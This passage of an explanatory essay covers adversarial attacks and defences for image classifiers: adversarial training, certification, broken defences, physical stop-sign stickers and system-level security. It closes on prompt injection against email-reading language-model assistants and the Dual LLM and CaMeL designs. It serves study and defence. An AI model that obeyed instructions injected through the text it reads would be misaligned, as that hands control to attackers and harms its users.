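Mądry and co-authors put the attack inside the training procedure. Write θ for the model's parameters. Ordinary training looks for the θ that minimises average loss. Adversarial training looks for the θ that minimises average loss after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to each example:

minimise over θ:  E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], the maximum being over all δ with ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε

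During training, the computer repeatedly draws a small batch of pictures, runs PGD against the current model on each one, and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked versions. It has to rerun the attack each time because the model keeps changing, and pictures that fooled it earlier may no longer do so. A theorem by John Danskin supports the method: if the attack has found the worst change, the gradient at that point also gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. PGD isn't guaranteed to find the worst change, so training against a weak attack may make the model resistant only to that attack.

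Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. Each PGD step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, the same work as an ordinary training step. Mądry and co-authors used seven attack steps on CIFAR-10, so each update took about eight times the usual computation. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) identifies this repeated attack as the reason the method is hard to scale up, and a later section covers what happens when developers do scale it. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reduced the computation by using a single attack step from a random start. Its model, a fairly small network, reached 43.21% robust accuracy on RobustBench, against 44.04% for the model by Mądry and co-authors.

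Adversarial training also makes models less accurate on ordinary pictures. Papers on defences rarely report how much less, because they tend to compare a new defended model with older defended ones. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected all 186 defended models from four RobustBench leaderboards and looked up the accuracy of undefended models. Where he found a figure for exactly the same architecture, the defended models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet, both under the l_∞ limits. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the average drop was 14 points. These figures are approximate, because Bunzel took the undefended results from published papers and software libraries rather than retraining the models under common conditions.

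Part of this loss may be unavoidable. Dimitris Tsipras and co-authors gave a simple example in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019). Suppose a model has one clue that is right 95% of the time and is too large for an attacker to alter, and 10,000 faint clues that each lean towards the right answer by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Each faint clue is almost worthless alone, but their average is right more than 99% of the time, so an ordinary model will use them. An attacker who can shift each faint clue by 0.06 can make them lean towards the wrong answer instead, and their average is then wrong more than 99% of the time. A robust model has to ignore the faint clues, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

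Real pictures may not divide so neatly, and engineers have found ways to recover some of the lost accuracy. MixedNUTS, a 2024 system on RobustBench that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, correctly classifies 95.19% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and has a robust accuracy of 69.71%. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures is slightly higher than the undefended network's on the same leaderboard, but it needs two networks.

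### Certification by randomized smoothing

Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible. Even for networks with a single layer, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in all cases. Attacks give only an upper bound. A certificate is a proof that the model classifies a particular picture correctly under every permitted change, so the share of pictures with certificates gives a lower bound.

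Randomized smoothing is the best-known way to certify large networks. It turns any classifier into a new one that adds random noise to the input many times, asks the original classifier about each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every value. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), proved that if the original classifier gives the top class with probability at least p_A and every other class with probability at most p_B, the new classifier's answer can't change within an l_2 distance of

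R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If the tester knows only p_A, the cautious assumption is that one other class has all the remaining probability, and the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The noisy copies form a cloud around the picture, and an attacker who alters the picture moves the whole cloud. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies labelled "cat" from the rest, and the attacker moves the cloud directly toward it. Since 90% of the cloud lies on the "cat" side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the centre. Until the attacker has moved the centre that far, more than half of the cloud is still labelled "cat". The proof shows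 that no other arrangement is worse, so the guarantee holds for any classifier and any attack within the radius.

The radius is larger when the classifier gives the same answer to noisy copies more consistently. At a probability of 99% the radius is 1.16, and at 60% it is only 0.13. The tester can't observe these probabilities, so they have to be estimated from samples, with an allowance for sampling error. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the tester can be 99.9% confident that the true probability is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 1.9. Reaching a much larger radius this way would take vastly more samples. Adding more noise also widens the radius, but it hides detail that the classifier needs.

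Cohen and co-authors certified that their network classifies 49% of ImageNet test images correctly under any l_2 change of up to 0.5. That was remarkable for a network of that size in 2019, but the guarantee covers a small region. A change of 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ordinary ImageNet input, moves each value by a third of one brightness step. Similarly, an l_2 radius of 0.64 on CIFAR-10 guarantees safety against l_∞ changes of up to about 3/255, well short of the 8/255 used on the leaderboard.

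Some other methods certify l_∞ changes directly, but their models are much less accurate on unaltered pictures. One 2020 entry on RobustBench is provably correct on 32.24% of CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255, and attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. However, it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

### How defences kept failing

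Most defences have come without proofs, and attackers have broken most of those soon after publication. Carlini and colleagues blame the difficulty of testing. When a standard attack fails against a defence, its developer concludes that the defence works, but the attack may have failed for reasons that have little to do with robustness.

The most common reason is gradient masking, in which the defence makes the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the errors. Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the picture. A tiny change in a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. A change large enough to cross a rounding threshold can still reach the errors.

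Anish Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). The defences came from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and their designers claimed, without proof, that they withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Keeping to the threat model in each paper, the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly. They attacked rounding and similar tricks by running the real defence forwards but replacing the operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For example, they could treat rounding as if it left the value unchanged. They attacked defences that altered the input at random by averaging the gradient over many random draws. The adversarial training of Mądry and co-authors was one of the two defences that did not rely on hidden gradients.

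Developers then began to include adaptive attacks in their papers, but this helped less than one might expect. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr, Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Mądry got past all thirteen defences they chose from leading conferences, although most of the developers had tried to test theirs with adaptive attacks. They chose the defences for their teaching value, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field. Their attacks were often simpler than those in the original papers. The attacks worked because the researchers had correctly diagnosed why each earlier attack failed, and the reason differed between defences.

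The RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 records some of this history. A defence from ICLR 2020 classifies 93.79% of ordinary pictures correctly, but only 0.26% of attacked ones. For another, from the 2019 International Conference on Computer Vision, the figures are 89.16% and 0.28%. A third had 18.50% robust accuracy under the standard test, but running two of the test's attacks for longer reduced that to 7.40%.

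Carlini and Wagner tested defences against an attacker who didn't know the defences were in place, to show that some failed even then. Other researchers later cited their paper as a reason to study that kind of attacker, and Carlini and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner now regret not making their purpose clear.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Tailoring an attack to every new defence takes time and skill, and two testers may reach different results. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein proposed a standard suite called AutoAttack in 2020. According to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), AutoAttack became popular because it has fixed settings, checks its own progress and combines several different methods. It runs four attacks in order, each only on the images that the earlier attacks failed to make the model misclassify.

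The first two attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the usual training loss and can fail on a network that produces very large scores, because the loss becomes almost flat and the gradient rounds to zero. A developer could cause this by multiplying all the scores by 100, without changing any of the network's answers. The other uses a ratio of differences between scores, which stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by the same number. The third attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, changes randomly placed squares of the picture and keeps the changes that help. It doesn't use the gradient, so hiding the gradient doesn't protect against it.

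A demonstration in the software that Croce and colleagues distribute with RobustBench shows why the choice of attack matters. On 50 CIFAR-10 pictures, a defended model gets 92% right before any attack. Its accuracy falls to 58% under an ordinary PGD attack, to 54% under the first part of AutoAttack, and to 52% after adding a second version of PGD. The model is the same throughout, so the tests with weaker attacks overestimated its robustness.

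RobustBench applies the full suite to every model it accepts. To keep the results reliable, Croce and colleagues exclude models that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or solve an optimisation problem for each input. They admit that this may bias the leaderboard, since a good defence could fall into one of these groups. Randomized smoothing, for example, behaves randomly, but its guarantees don't depend on attacks. The software also flags results that look untrustworthy, and the leaderboard lists a lower robust accuracy for a model if anyone finds a better attack on it.

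Such corrections still matter. A 2021 model that used differential equations scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but fell to 64.20% when testers added an attack prepared on the model it was derived from. *MeanSparse* (2024) describes a method that suppresses small variations in the values inside a trained network. The method appeared to raise the robust accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 model of the time to 75.28%. That figure fell to 73.10%, slightly below the model's score without the method, in a test that replaced the suppression step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. At least part of the apparent gain had come from hidden gradients, a problem Athalye and co-authors had described six years earlier.

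A standard suite has other limits. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* found that one model can be more robust than another under some attack settings and less robust under others, so a ranking at a single ε may not hold at a different one. The suite is also slow for large models. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, found that it took 5.4 hours to test one large network on 1,000 pictures with a modern graphics processor. They propose a much faster score based on whether a model's gradient follows the outlines in a picture. It ranked about 84% of pairs of models in the same order as the attacks did. That may be good enough to decide which models to test properly, but the score doesn't measure how many pictures an attacker could turn into errors.

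### The best results so far

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose steadily from 2018 to 2024, according to RobustBench's current figures. The table shows the best model published in each selected year, with the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for it.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended network | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Best of 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
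| Best of 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Best of 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best of 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Best of 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2018 model is by Mądry and co-authors. The 2024 model, by Brian Bartoldson and co-authors, still ranked first in April 2026. It is a much larger network, and its developers trained it on 300 million artificial images in addition to the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the leaderboards had no model newer than 2024, so the slowdown may partly reflect fewer submissions.

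The best robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 is about 60%, but the exact figure is in doubt. *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024) lists the leading model of its time, a large Swin network, at 78.92% ordinary and 59.56% robust accuracy, and claims 60.04% robust accuracy for an adjusted version. Bunzel's top entry is the same Swin network with MeanSparse added, at 78.80% and 62.12%. That robust figure comes from AutoAttack alone, which overestimated MeanSparse's robustness on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues list the model with MeanSparse at 58.92%, which would again put it just below the network without MeanSparse.

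A robust accuracy of 73.71% means that the model misclassifies more than a quarter of the test pictures when an attacker with full knowledge can alter them. This includes the 6.32% it gets wrong without an attack. The attack succeeds on about one in five of the pictures the model would otherwise classify correctly. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and its pictures are 32 pixels wide.

Perfect robustness may be impossible under this limit, even in principle. Bartoldson and co-authors showed people some of the attacked pictures that had fooled their best model. They estimated that human accuracy under such attacks would level off near 90%, because some of the altered pictures no longer clearly matched their labels. Their human study was small, but if the estimate is right, eight brightness steps are sometimes enough to change the correct answer on pictures this tiny, and the test's labels are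 slightly less reliable than researchers assumed.

### Is it a toy problem?

By 2020 researchers had written more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples. A critic could reasonably ask why so many people work on a problem that Gilmer and colleagues could not match to any real product. Goodfellow, who did much to make the problem popular, called it a toy game in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the slides for a 2018 talk. He compared it to the fruit fly, which biologists study because it is convenient. He considered the problem useful for basic research because it is clearly defined and difficult, but irrelevant to most practical purposes.

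The comparison holds up fairly well for methods. Work on small changes produced a working definition of robust accuracy, proofs that apply to large networks, and lessons about how testers fool themselves. None of this depends on real attackers keeping their changes within a fixed limit. Croce and colleagues add that training against small changes has uses outside security, such as making a model's gradients easier for people to interpret and helping models learn new tasks.

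The comparison with fruit flies is weaker as an argument about defences. A fruit fly shares much of its biology with larger animals, so findings often transfer to them. But a model that resists changes of 8/255 may not resist other changes, so its developers have to test for those separately. Carlini and colleagues claim only that failure carries over to harder problems, and they say explicitly that success does not.

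Goodfellow's defence also doesn't cover papers that cite security as their motivation but study only small changes. Their usual example is an attacker who makes a self-driving car misread a road sign. Carlini and colleagues use this example too, but add in a footnote that real adversaries may have little financial reason to attack self-driving cars.

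## The case for studying attackers as they really operate

Gilmer and colleagues criticize papers that promise better security but test only small, bounded changes. They surveyed these papers and found that well over fifty used nearly the same rules, which let the attacker change a randomly chosen input by up to ε in some norm. They could not find a real attacker who fits these rules.

The argument starts from the attacker's goal, such as a crashed car or an infected computer. An attacker will take the easiest route to that goal, which rarely depends on a change that people can't see. When an attacker does want to avoid attention, a norm is a poor guide to what people notice. A defence against small changes therefore blocks a route that attackers have little reason to take. If the defence also increases the model's ordinary errors, it makes other routes easier.

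Hendrycks and colleagues reached a milder conclusion in 2021. They accept that simplified problems help research, but warn against focusing too much on any one of them.

### The stop sign

Papers on small changes to inputs often justify their work with the example of an attacker who alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars fail to stop. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could knock the sign over, put a bag over it, or cover it with a picture of another sign. None of these methods requires any knowledge of machine learning, and knocking the sign over works whatever the light or the car's viewing angle.

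Researchers have nevertheless fooled classifiers with altered signs. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, had white-box access to two sign classifiers they had built themselves. They photographed stop signs from different distances and angles, artificially varied the brightness and position, and searched for a single pattern that would produce a chosen wrong answer across all the pictures. They confined the pattern to a few patches of the sign and penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce. Then they printed the patches as black and white stickers and put them on a real sign.

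In a stationary test, the first classifier labeled the sign "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away. In video from a car approaching at up to 20 mph, it made the same error in 84.8% of the sampled frames. The second classifier labeled the sign "Speed Limit 80" from 80% of the positions and in 87.5% of the frames. Stickers that imitated graffiti lettering fooled the first classifier from only two-thirds of the positions.

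The researchers cropped every picture by hand to show the sign, but a car has to find the sign itself. When they used partly random crops instead, the first classifier gave the wrong answer they had chosen 70% of the time, and the second did so 60% of the time. Both classifiers were still wrong at least 90% of the time.

Cars need a detector, a model that locates objects in a scene as well as naming them. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) gives its finding in its title. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, then adapted their attack to detectors by searching for a pattern that lowered the highest stop-sign probability anywhere in the scene, using simulated signs of many sizes and positions. Their stickers hid a stop sign from YOLO v2, a leading detector at the time, in 85% of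 video frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. Their full-size printed posters also fooled Faster R-CNN, a detector they had not used to design the attack, in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors.

A commercial car is harder to study because the attacker doesn't have its model. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first success of this kind, using printed speed-limit signs that consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving. A broader test by Wang, Xie and colleagues, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), was less favourable to the attacker. They reproduced three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt's team, and prepared each on two public models. They then tested the attacks on four recent car models from brands that sell well in the United States, using stop signs and 25 mph signs. Two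 of the 30 combinations of attack, public model, sign and car worked. Both involved stop signs and the same car, and both worked in all three runs. That is a success rate of 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported when they moved their attacks to unfamiliar models.

Wang and colleagues think one reason is that the cars store detected signs in memory. In three of the four models, the system kept a sign in memory until the car had passed its position, even when the researchers removed the sign for a minute. An attacker trying to hide a sign from such a car has to succeed every time the system might detect it. Suppose the system has ten independent chances to detect a sign, and stickers have an 85% chance of hiding it each time. The chance of hiding it all ten times is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't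 there, because one success is enough.

The researchers drove at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park and ran each test only three times, so the exact rate could differ on a road. Still, the results fit the argument about attackers' effort, since a bag over a stop sign is more reliable than stickers for making a car miss it. The advantage of stickers is that human drivers still stop and may not report the sign, which is why Eykholt and colleagues made theirs look like graffiti. But an attacker whose changes only have to pass for vandalism can make them large and visible, and may need to, because a camera might not register very faint ones.

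### Malware, pirated films and false faces

Malware is another common example in papers on small changes, and it fits their rules no better. Gilmer and colleagues found at least two papers that defended malware detectors by assuming the attacker would change only a limited number of the features the detector extracts from a program. A malware author needs a file that still does its damage, and has no reason to respect such a limit or to start from a randomly chosen malicious program. Hendrycks and colleagues add that malware doesn't have to resemble any harmless software, as long as it gets past the detector.

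An imperfect detector may be worth having if it relies on features that take attackers a lot of effort to alter. Gilmer and colleagues note that companies often use statistical detectors where attackers have little incentive to evade them, for example to catch known malware from unsophisticated groups or to send suspicious files to the right expert.

Film pirates can crop or rotate the picture because their viewers will put up with it. Someone who posts an intimate picture to humiliate another person can also make obvious edits, as long as the victim remains recognisable.

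Other examples fail because a person checks the machine's decision. Researchers have printed patterned spectacle frames that make a face recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else, but at a checkpoint with a guard, an attacker would do better with a prosthetic disguise that fools the guard as well. A driver who subtly alters his number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it may only send the photograph to a human reviewer. A clear spray that overexposes the photograph, a retractable cover or fake mud would hide the plate from both the camera and the reviewer. A cheque that makes a bank's software read too large an amount will look wrong to the first clerk who compares it with the recorded amount, so ordinary forgery may pay better.

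Gilmer and colleagues call their cases sketches and don't claim to know everything relevant about the systems. The cases show that easier routes exist, but determining how often attackers take them requires evidence from real incidents.

### What people notice

Some attackers do benefit from going unnoticed, but a norm is often a poor measure of how noticeable a change is. Hardly anyone will see a difference if a photograph is shifted one pixel to the left. Yet wherever a black area meets a white one, the shift changes some pixels by 255 brightness steps, about thirty times the limit of eight on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives slight rotations as another example and adds that, conversely, removing a few important edges can change what people see in a picture even though the norm of the change is small.

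Changing ε doesn't solve this, because one picture can look almost identical to the original while another at the same l_2 distance looks badly damaged. How much people notice also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search for differences.

Experiments with people support the criticism. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested whether several measures of distance match the point at which people just begin to notice a change. None did, including the usual norms and distances computed inside a neural network. The l_3 norm of the pixel changes came closest, but the results still varied considerably. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) describes attacks that alter colours or textures without any norm limit. In its user study, 598 online workers saw an altered picture beside the original for three seconds and chose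 the more realistic one. They chose the recoloured picture 47.6% of the time and the retextured one 43.3%, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference.

These findings count against using a norm as a stand-in for human perception. They are a weaker objection to its other use, letting a computer reuse the original label for an altered picture. Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy adopted the norm in 2014 because it made evaluation easy, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems.

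### A defended digit reader

Gilmer and colleagues tested how well a defence against small changes works against visible ones. They attacked the strongest defence then available for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It was a network that Mądry and co-authors had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Many researchers had tried to break it within that limit, but none had succeeded.

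The experiment used digits as a substitute for the intimate pictures. Gilmer's team let the attacker change the background freely but not the digit, which had to stay recognisable. They counted a pixel as part of the digit if it was brighter than 0.7 or within two steps of a pixel that was. The network's robust accuracy fell to 0%.

The simpler attack drew lines across the image at random angles and found an error after a median of six queries. It needed no information about the network's parameters, architecture or training data.

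Training the same network with a larger ε would not have solved the problem. The altered backgrounds moved the images so far from the originals that any ε large enough to include them would also have included pictures of other digits, and a network can't correctly give the same answer for both a 3 and an 8.

The result surprised nobody, including the experimenters, because Mądry and co-authors had designed the network only for changes within their limit. MNIST also makes the attack unusually easy to automate, since its digits are bright strokes on a black background. With a photograph, an attacker might have to mark out the background by hand. The experiment is best read as a warning against taking robust accuracy under one limit as evidence of general security.

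### What researchers could study instead

Gilmer and colleagues ask that security papers start from at least one real system and the people who attack it, and preferably secure that system. If a defence makes more errors on ordinary inputs, its developers should explain why the application can tolerate them. Researchers who mainly want to understand how neural networks behave could present their work as basic machine learning and drop the security claim.

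They also recommend starting with unskilled attackers. A developer could train a model on some families of visible change, such as borders and rotations, and test it on others, such as random lines. Failing this test would show that an attacker doesn't need expertise to beat the model, though passing would not prove that the model can withstand an expert. The test also avoids the difficult search for a worst case, which has misled many developers.

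Hendrycks and colleagues ask for research on attacks that people can see and on attacks whose form the defender doesn't know in advance. *Discussion and Author Responses* lists an earlier comment by Hendrycks and Gilmer on another team's work, which argued for a wider meaning of "robustness". That team agreed that models need to withstand a much broader set of changes.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want more work on attackers with limited access. Many successful attacks assume that the attacker has the whole network. If a company keeps its model private and only lets outsiders submit inputs, it may have a practical defence against attackers who can make few or no queries, even if white-box attacks still succeed. A social media company, for instance, might ban a user the first time he uploads a prohibited picture. If each random line had the same independent chance of fooling the digit reader,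 a median of six tries would mean a chance of about 12% per try. An attacker with a single try would then fail about seven times in eight, even though almost anyone could fool the same model with enough tries. This estimate doesn't account for attackers who open new accounts.

Their remaining suggestions concern what the defender has available. A self-driving car has several cameras, and an image that deceives one may not match what the others record. Most published defences stay fixed after training, but a deployed system could adapt to the attacks it receives.

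### The cost of realism

Visible, unrestricted attacks are much harder to score than attacks limited to small changes, because people have to judge every picture. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) tried to make the scoring manageable with a public contest.

The organisers chose a task that people find trivial, telling a bird from a bicycle. A defender would publish a complete model that could answer "bird", "bicycle" or abstain. The model had to answer at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures and make no mistakes on the ones it answered. An attacker could then submit any picture. One picture would break the defence if every human judge agreed that it plainly showed one of the two objects and the model confidently named the other. The first model to survive 90 days would win half of the prize money. Because people had to judge the pictures,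 the organisers planned to limit each team to ten attacks a day.

The organisers first held a warm-up with three fixed attacks to check that the task was feasible. On the leaderboard in the contest's repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, a standard network's accuracy ranged from 98.8% on the easiest test to 2.5% on the hardest. In April 2020, nineteen months after the paper appeared, the organisers were still verifying the first claimed solution to the warm-up and preparing to launch the main contest, according to a status note reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, a software directory. The contest may have had other problems, but researchers tested dozens of defences against small changes over the same period.

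A blog post about the paper by Gilmer and colleagues raises another difficulty, which is how to define a change that preserves a picture's content. If it means that a person would still see the same thing, a computer can apply the rule only if it can already group pictures as people do, and a model that could do that would hardly need defending. Gilmer and colleagues admit a version of this problem, since some of the best automatic measures of image similarity use neural networks, which are the systems that the measures are supposed to test.

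Results on small changes are easy to score, but they have not been reliable. As described earlier, many defences scored well at first and then failed against better attacks.

### Tomorrow's attacker

A defender who studies only current attackers may be unprepared for the next ones. Eykholt and colleagues defend their white-box experiments on these grounds, arguing that future defences need a measure of what a powerful adversary could do. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to adversarial examples, describes a defender who faces attacks invented after he deploys his model. He has to update the model using only the altered inputs, without seeing the method that produced them.

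Gilmer and colleagues accept that research should consider hypothetical threats, but would prioritize those based on real events. This is a weakness when attackers change methods quickly, as spammers do. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this weakness by explicitly including unforeseen attacks.

Uncertainty about future attackers is a good reason to test against skill and knowledge that today's attackers lack. It is a weaker reason to limit the size of the changes an attacker can make, because future attackers may have better tools but will have no more reason than today's to stop at eight brightness steps.

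### Which errors matter

Goodfellow's co-authors treat any rise in ordinary errors as a loss of security, but he looks at how easily an attacker can find and reuse errors. By his standard, small changes are a serious problem for an undefended network. The random lines are too, to a large extent, because an unskilled person can draw them and they worked even on a defended network.

He considers it too optimistic in most cases to assume that attackers will never appear and too pessimistic to assume that they always will. The comparison he reproduced included an undefended model, a heavily defended one and a compromise between the two. The compromise made fewer ordinary errors than the heavily defended model and resisted attack better than the undefended one, but at every proportion of attackers one of the other two had better overall accuracy. That comparison assumed attackers who make small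 changes. Gilmer and colleagues note that a developer could make the same comparison for any threat model, including one in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures until one fails. The choice of model then depends on how many attackers of each kind the developer expects, which the paper does not estimate for any real system.

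## The case for securing the whole system rather than the model

The choice of model matters less if an attacker gains little by fooling it. Security engineers assume that some part of a system will fail and design the rest to limit the damage. A bank does this when it requires a second signature on large payments, even though it trusts its clerks. An engineer securing a machine learning system assumes that someone will find an input that fools the model, and asks what that person could do next.

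Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) argue for securing the whole system in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, after testing machine learning systems used by millions of people, to which they had full access. The weaknesses they found were often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. For example, if one model failed to stop an invalid input, the next model had to act on data it wasn't built to handle. Making each model more accurate would not have fixed these errors.

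### Raising the attacker's costs

Engineers can rarely stop every attack, so they try to make attacks not worth carrying out. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew all the software and the model's parameters. They suggest that a system should stop answering someone who has submitted several wrong inputs.

Advocates of securing the whole system recommend using several models that check one another, and rejecting inputs that should never reach the model, such as a printed picture of a road sign or a recording of someone's voice. They prefer to put these checks in separate software around the main model, because engineers can update a separate check as soon as a new attack appears. The model itself is slower to replace, since other programs often depend on the exact form of its outputs.

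A model that screens inputs can also be fooled. Evtimov and colleagues found that the screening methods were less robust than the models they protected. The researchers give no figures for how much their suggestions reduced successful attacks.

### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare the cost of attacks with the cost of hardening a model. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that come from attackers, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes no more errors on attacks than on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is worth having only when

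z < pA

If a model is 95% accurate and attackers supply 1% of its inputs, a company should accept an accuracy loss of at most 0.95 percentage points. Bunzel found an average loss of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, which would be worth accepting only if attackers supplied more than about 8% of inputs.

These assumptions favour the robust model, since even the best robust models still fail under many attacks. However, errors rarely all cost the same. A bank can often recover money from an ordinary borrower who should not have received a loan, but a criminal may move it abroad at once. If attacks make up 1% of inputs and the robust model loses 7.9 points of accuracy, the same calculation favours robustness once a successful attack costs about nine times as much as an ordinary error. The calculation leaves out the extra cost of training.

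Raff and colleagues argue that most companies can reduce the share of inputs that come from attackers more cheaply than they can make a model robust. A company can require a credit card or a security key before it gives anyone a prediction, and it can retrain the model regularly so that old attacks stop working. It can also estimate the attackers' share by having experts check a random sample of predictions. If the experts can reliably recognise an attack and they find none in 1,000 predictions, the company can be about 95% confident that attackers supply less than 0.3% of inputs.

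Raff and colleagues recommend a cryptographic signature for each training example and its label to guard against poisoning. If anyone later changes either, the signature no longer matches. This protects data the company has already collected, but it can't show that a web page was free of poisoned data when the company copied it. Raff and colleagues considered poisoning unrealistic for most attackers, partly because they expected it to require changing a lot of data. Souly and colleagues later found that 250 documents can be enough, which weakens that judgement.

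One case that Raff and colleagues discuss is a fraud against a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to approve invoices. Criminals used stolen photographs and faked videos to pass the check and obtained $77 million. A better face recognition model might have stopped them, but Raff and colleagues would instead have required people to register in person and receive a cryptographic key.

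Raff and colleagues still recommend robust models for some organisations, including governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. They also cite Cylance, an anti-virus product that people could install at home and study for as long as they liked. Researchers worked out which pieces of text its list of safe programs relied on, then added them to malicious files to get past the detector. As companies close other routes, Raff and colleagues expect attacks on models to become the easiest remaining option for more attackers.

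### Several sensors

A self-driving car can check one sensor against another. A camera records colour and brightness, while a lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Evtimov and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers projected false pedestrians, stop signs and lane markings onto and around a road. The projections could make an autonomous vehicle stop or leave its lane. A projected pedestrian has no depth, so where the camera detects a person, the lidar should detect only flat road. Depth helps less against projected lane markings, because real ones are flat too.

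The benefit of a second sensor depends on how the car combines the two sensors' outputs. Suppose an attack on the camera succeeds 80% of the time, and the lidar independently makes the same error 1% of the time (the figures are invented). The table shows how often the car does what the attacker wants.

| When the car brakes | Attacker hides a real obstacle | Attacker creates a false one |
|---|---|---|
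| Either sensor reports an obstacle | 0.8% | 80.2% |
| Both sensors report an obstacle | 80.2% | 0.8% |
| Two of three sensors report an obstacle | 1.6% | 1.6% |

With two sensors, each rule for combining their outputs protects against one attack and leaves the car open to the other. Evtimov and colleagues found this kind of weakness in deployed systems, where the combining rule mattered as much as the models. A third sensor that also errs 1% of the time protects against both attacks but adds cost.

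The low figures no longer apply if the attacker finds one change that affects every sensor. A solid object in the road can be such a change, because its surface can mislead the camera while its shape misleads the lidar. Evtimov and colleagues cite physical objects that mislead lidar-based models, but note that these are more conspicuous and harder to make than the stickers and patches used against cameras. The sensors also feed into the same software, which combines their outputs, so adding sensors does not protect against an attack on that software.

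A system can also check whether a model's answers stay consistent over time. In tests on video, Evtimov and colleagues found that a physical attack often worked in some frames and failed in others, so they suggest treating rapid changes in a model's answer as a possible sign of attack.

### Separating instructions from data

When a language model reads an email for a user, it receives the user's request and the email as one sequence of text, and developers have no reliable way to make it obey only the request. One response is to train another model to recognise malicious text. Willison (2025) objects in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that a detector which catches 99% of attacks is not secure enough, because attackers will search for the other 1%.

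In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), the software developer Simon Willison suggested a different approach that uses two language models. The privileged model plans the work and can use tools, such as a program that sends email, but it never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools.

Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a gap in this design and proposed CaMeL in 2025 to close it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. Following Willison's account, CaMeL would handle the request like this:

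1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program gets the last email, extracts an address and sends the reminder there.
2. A separate piece of software, the interpreter, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches a tag that records where the text came from and who may read it.
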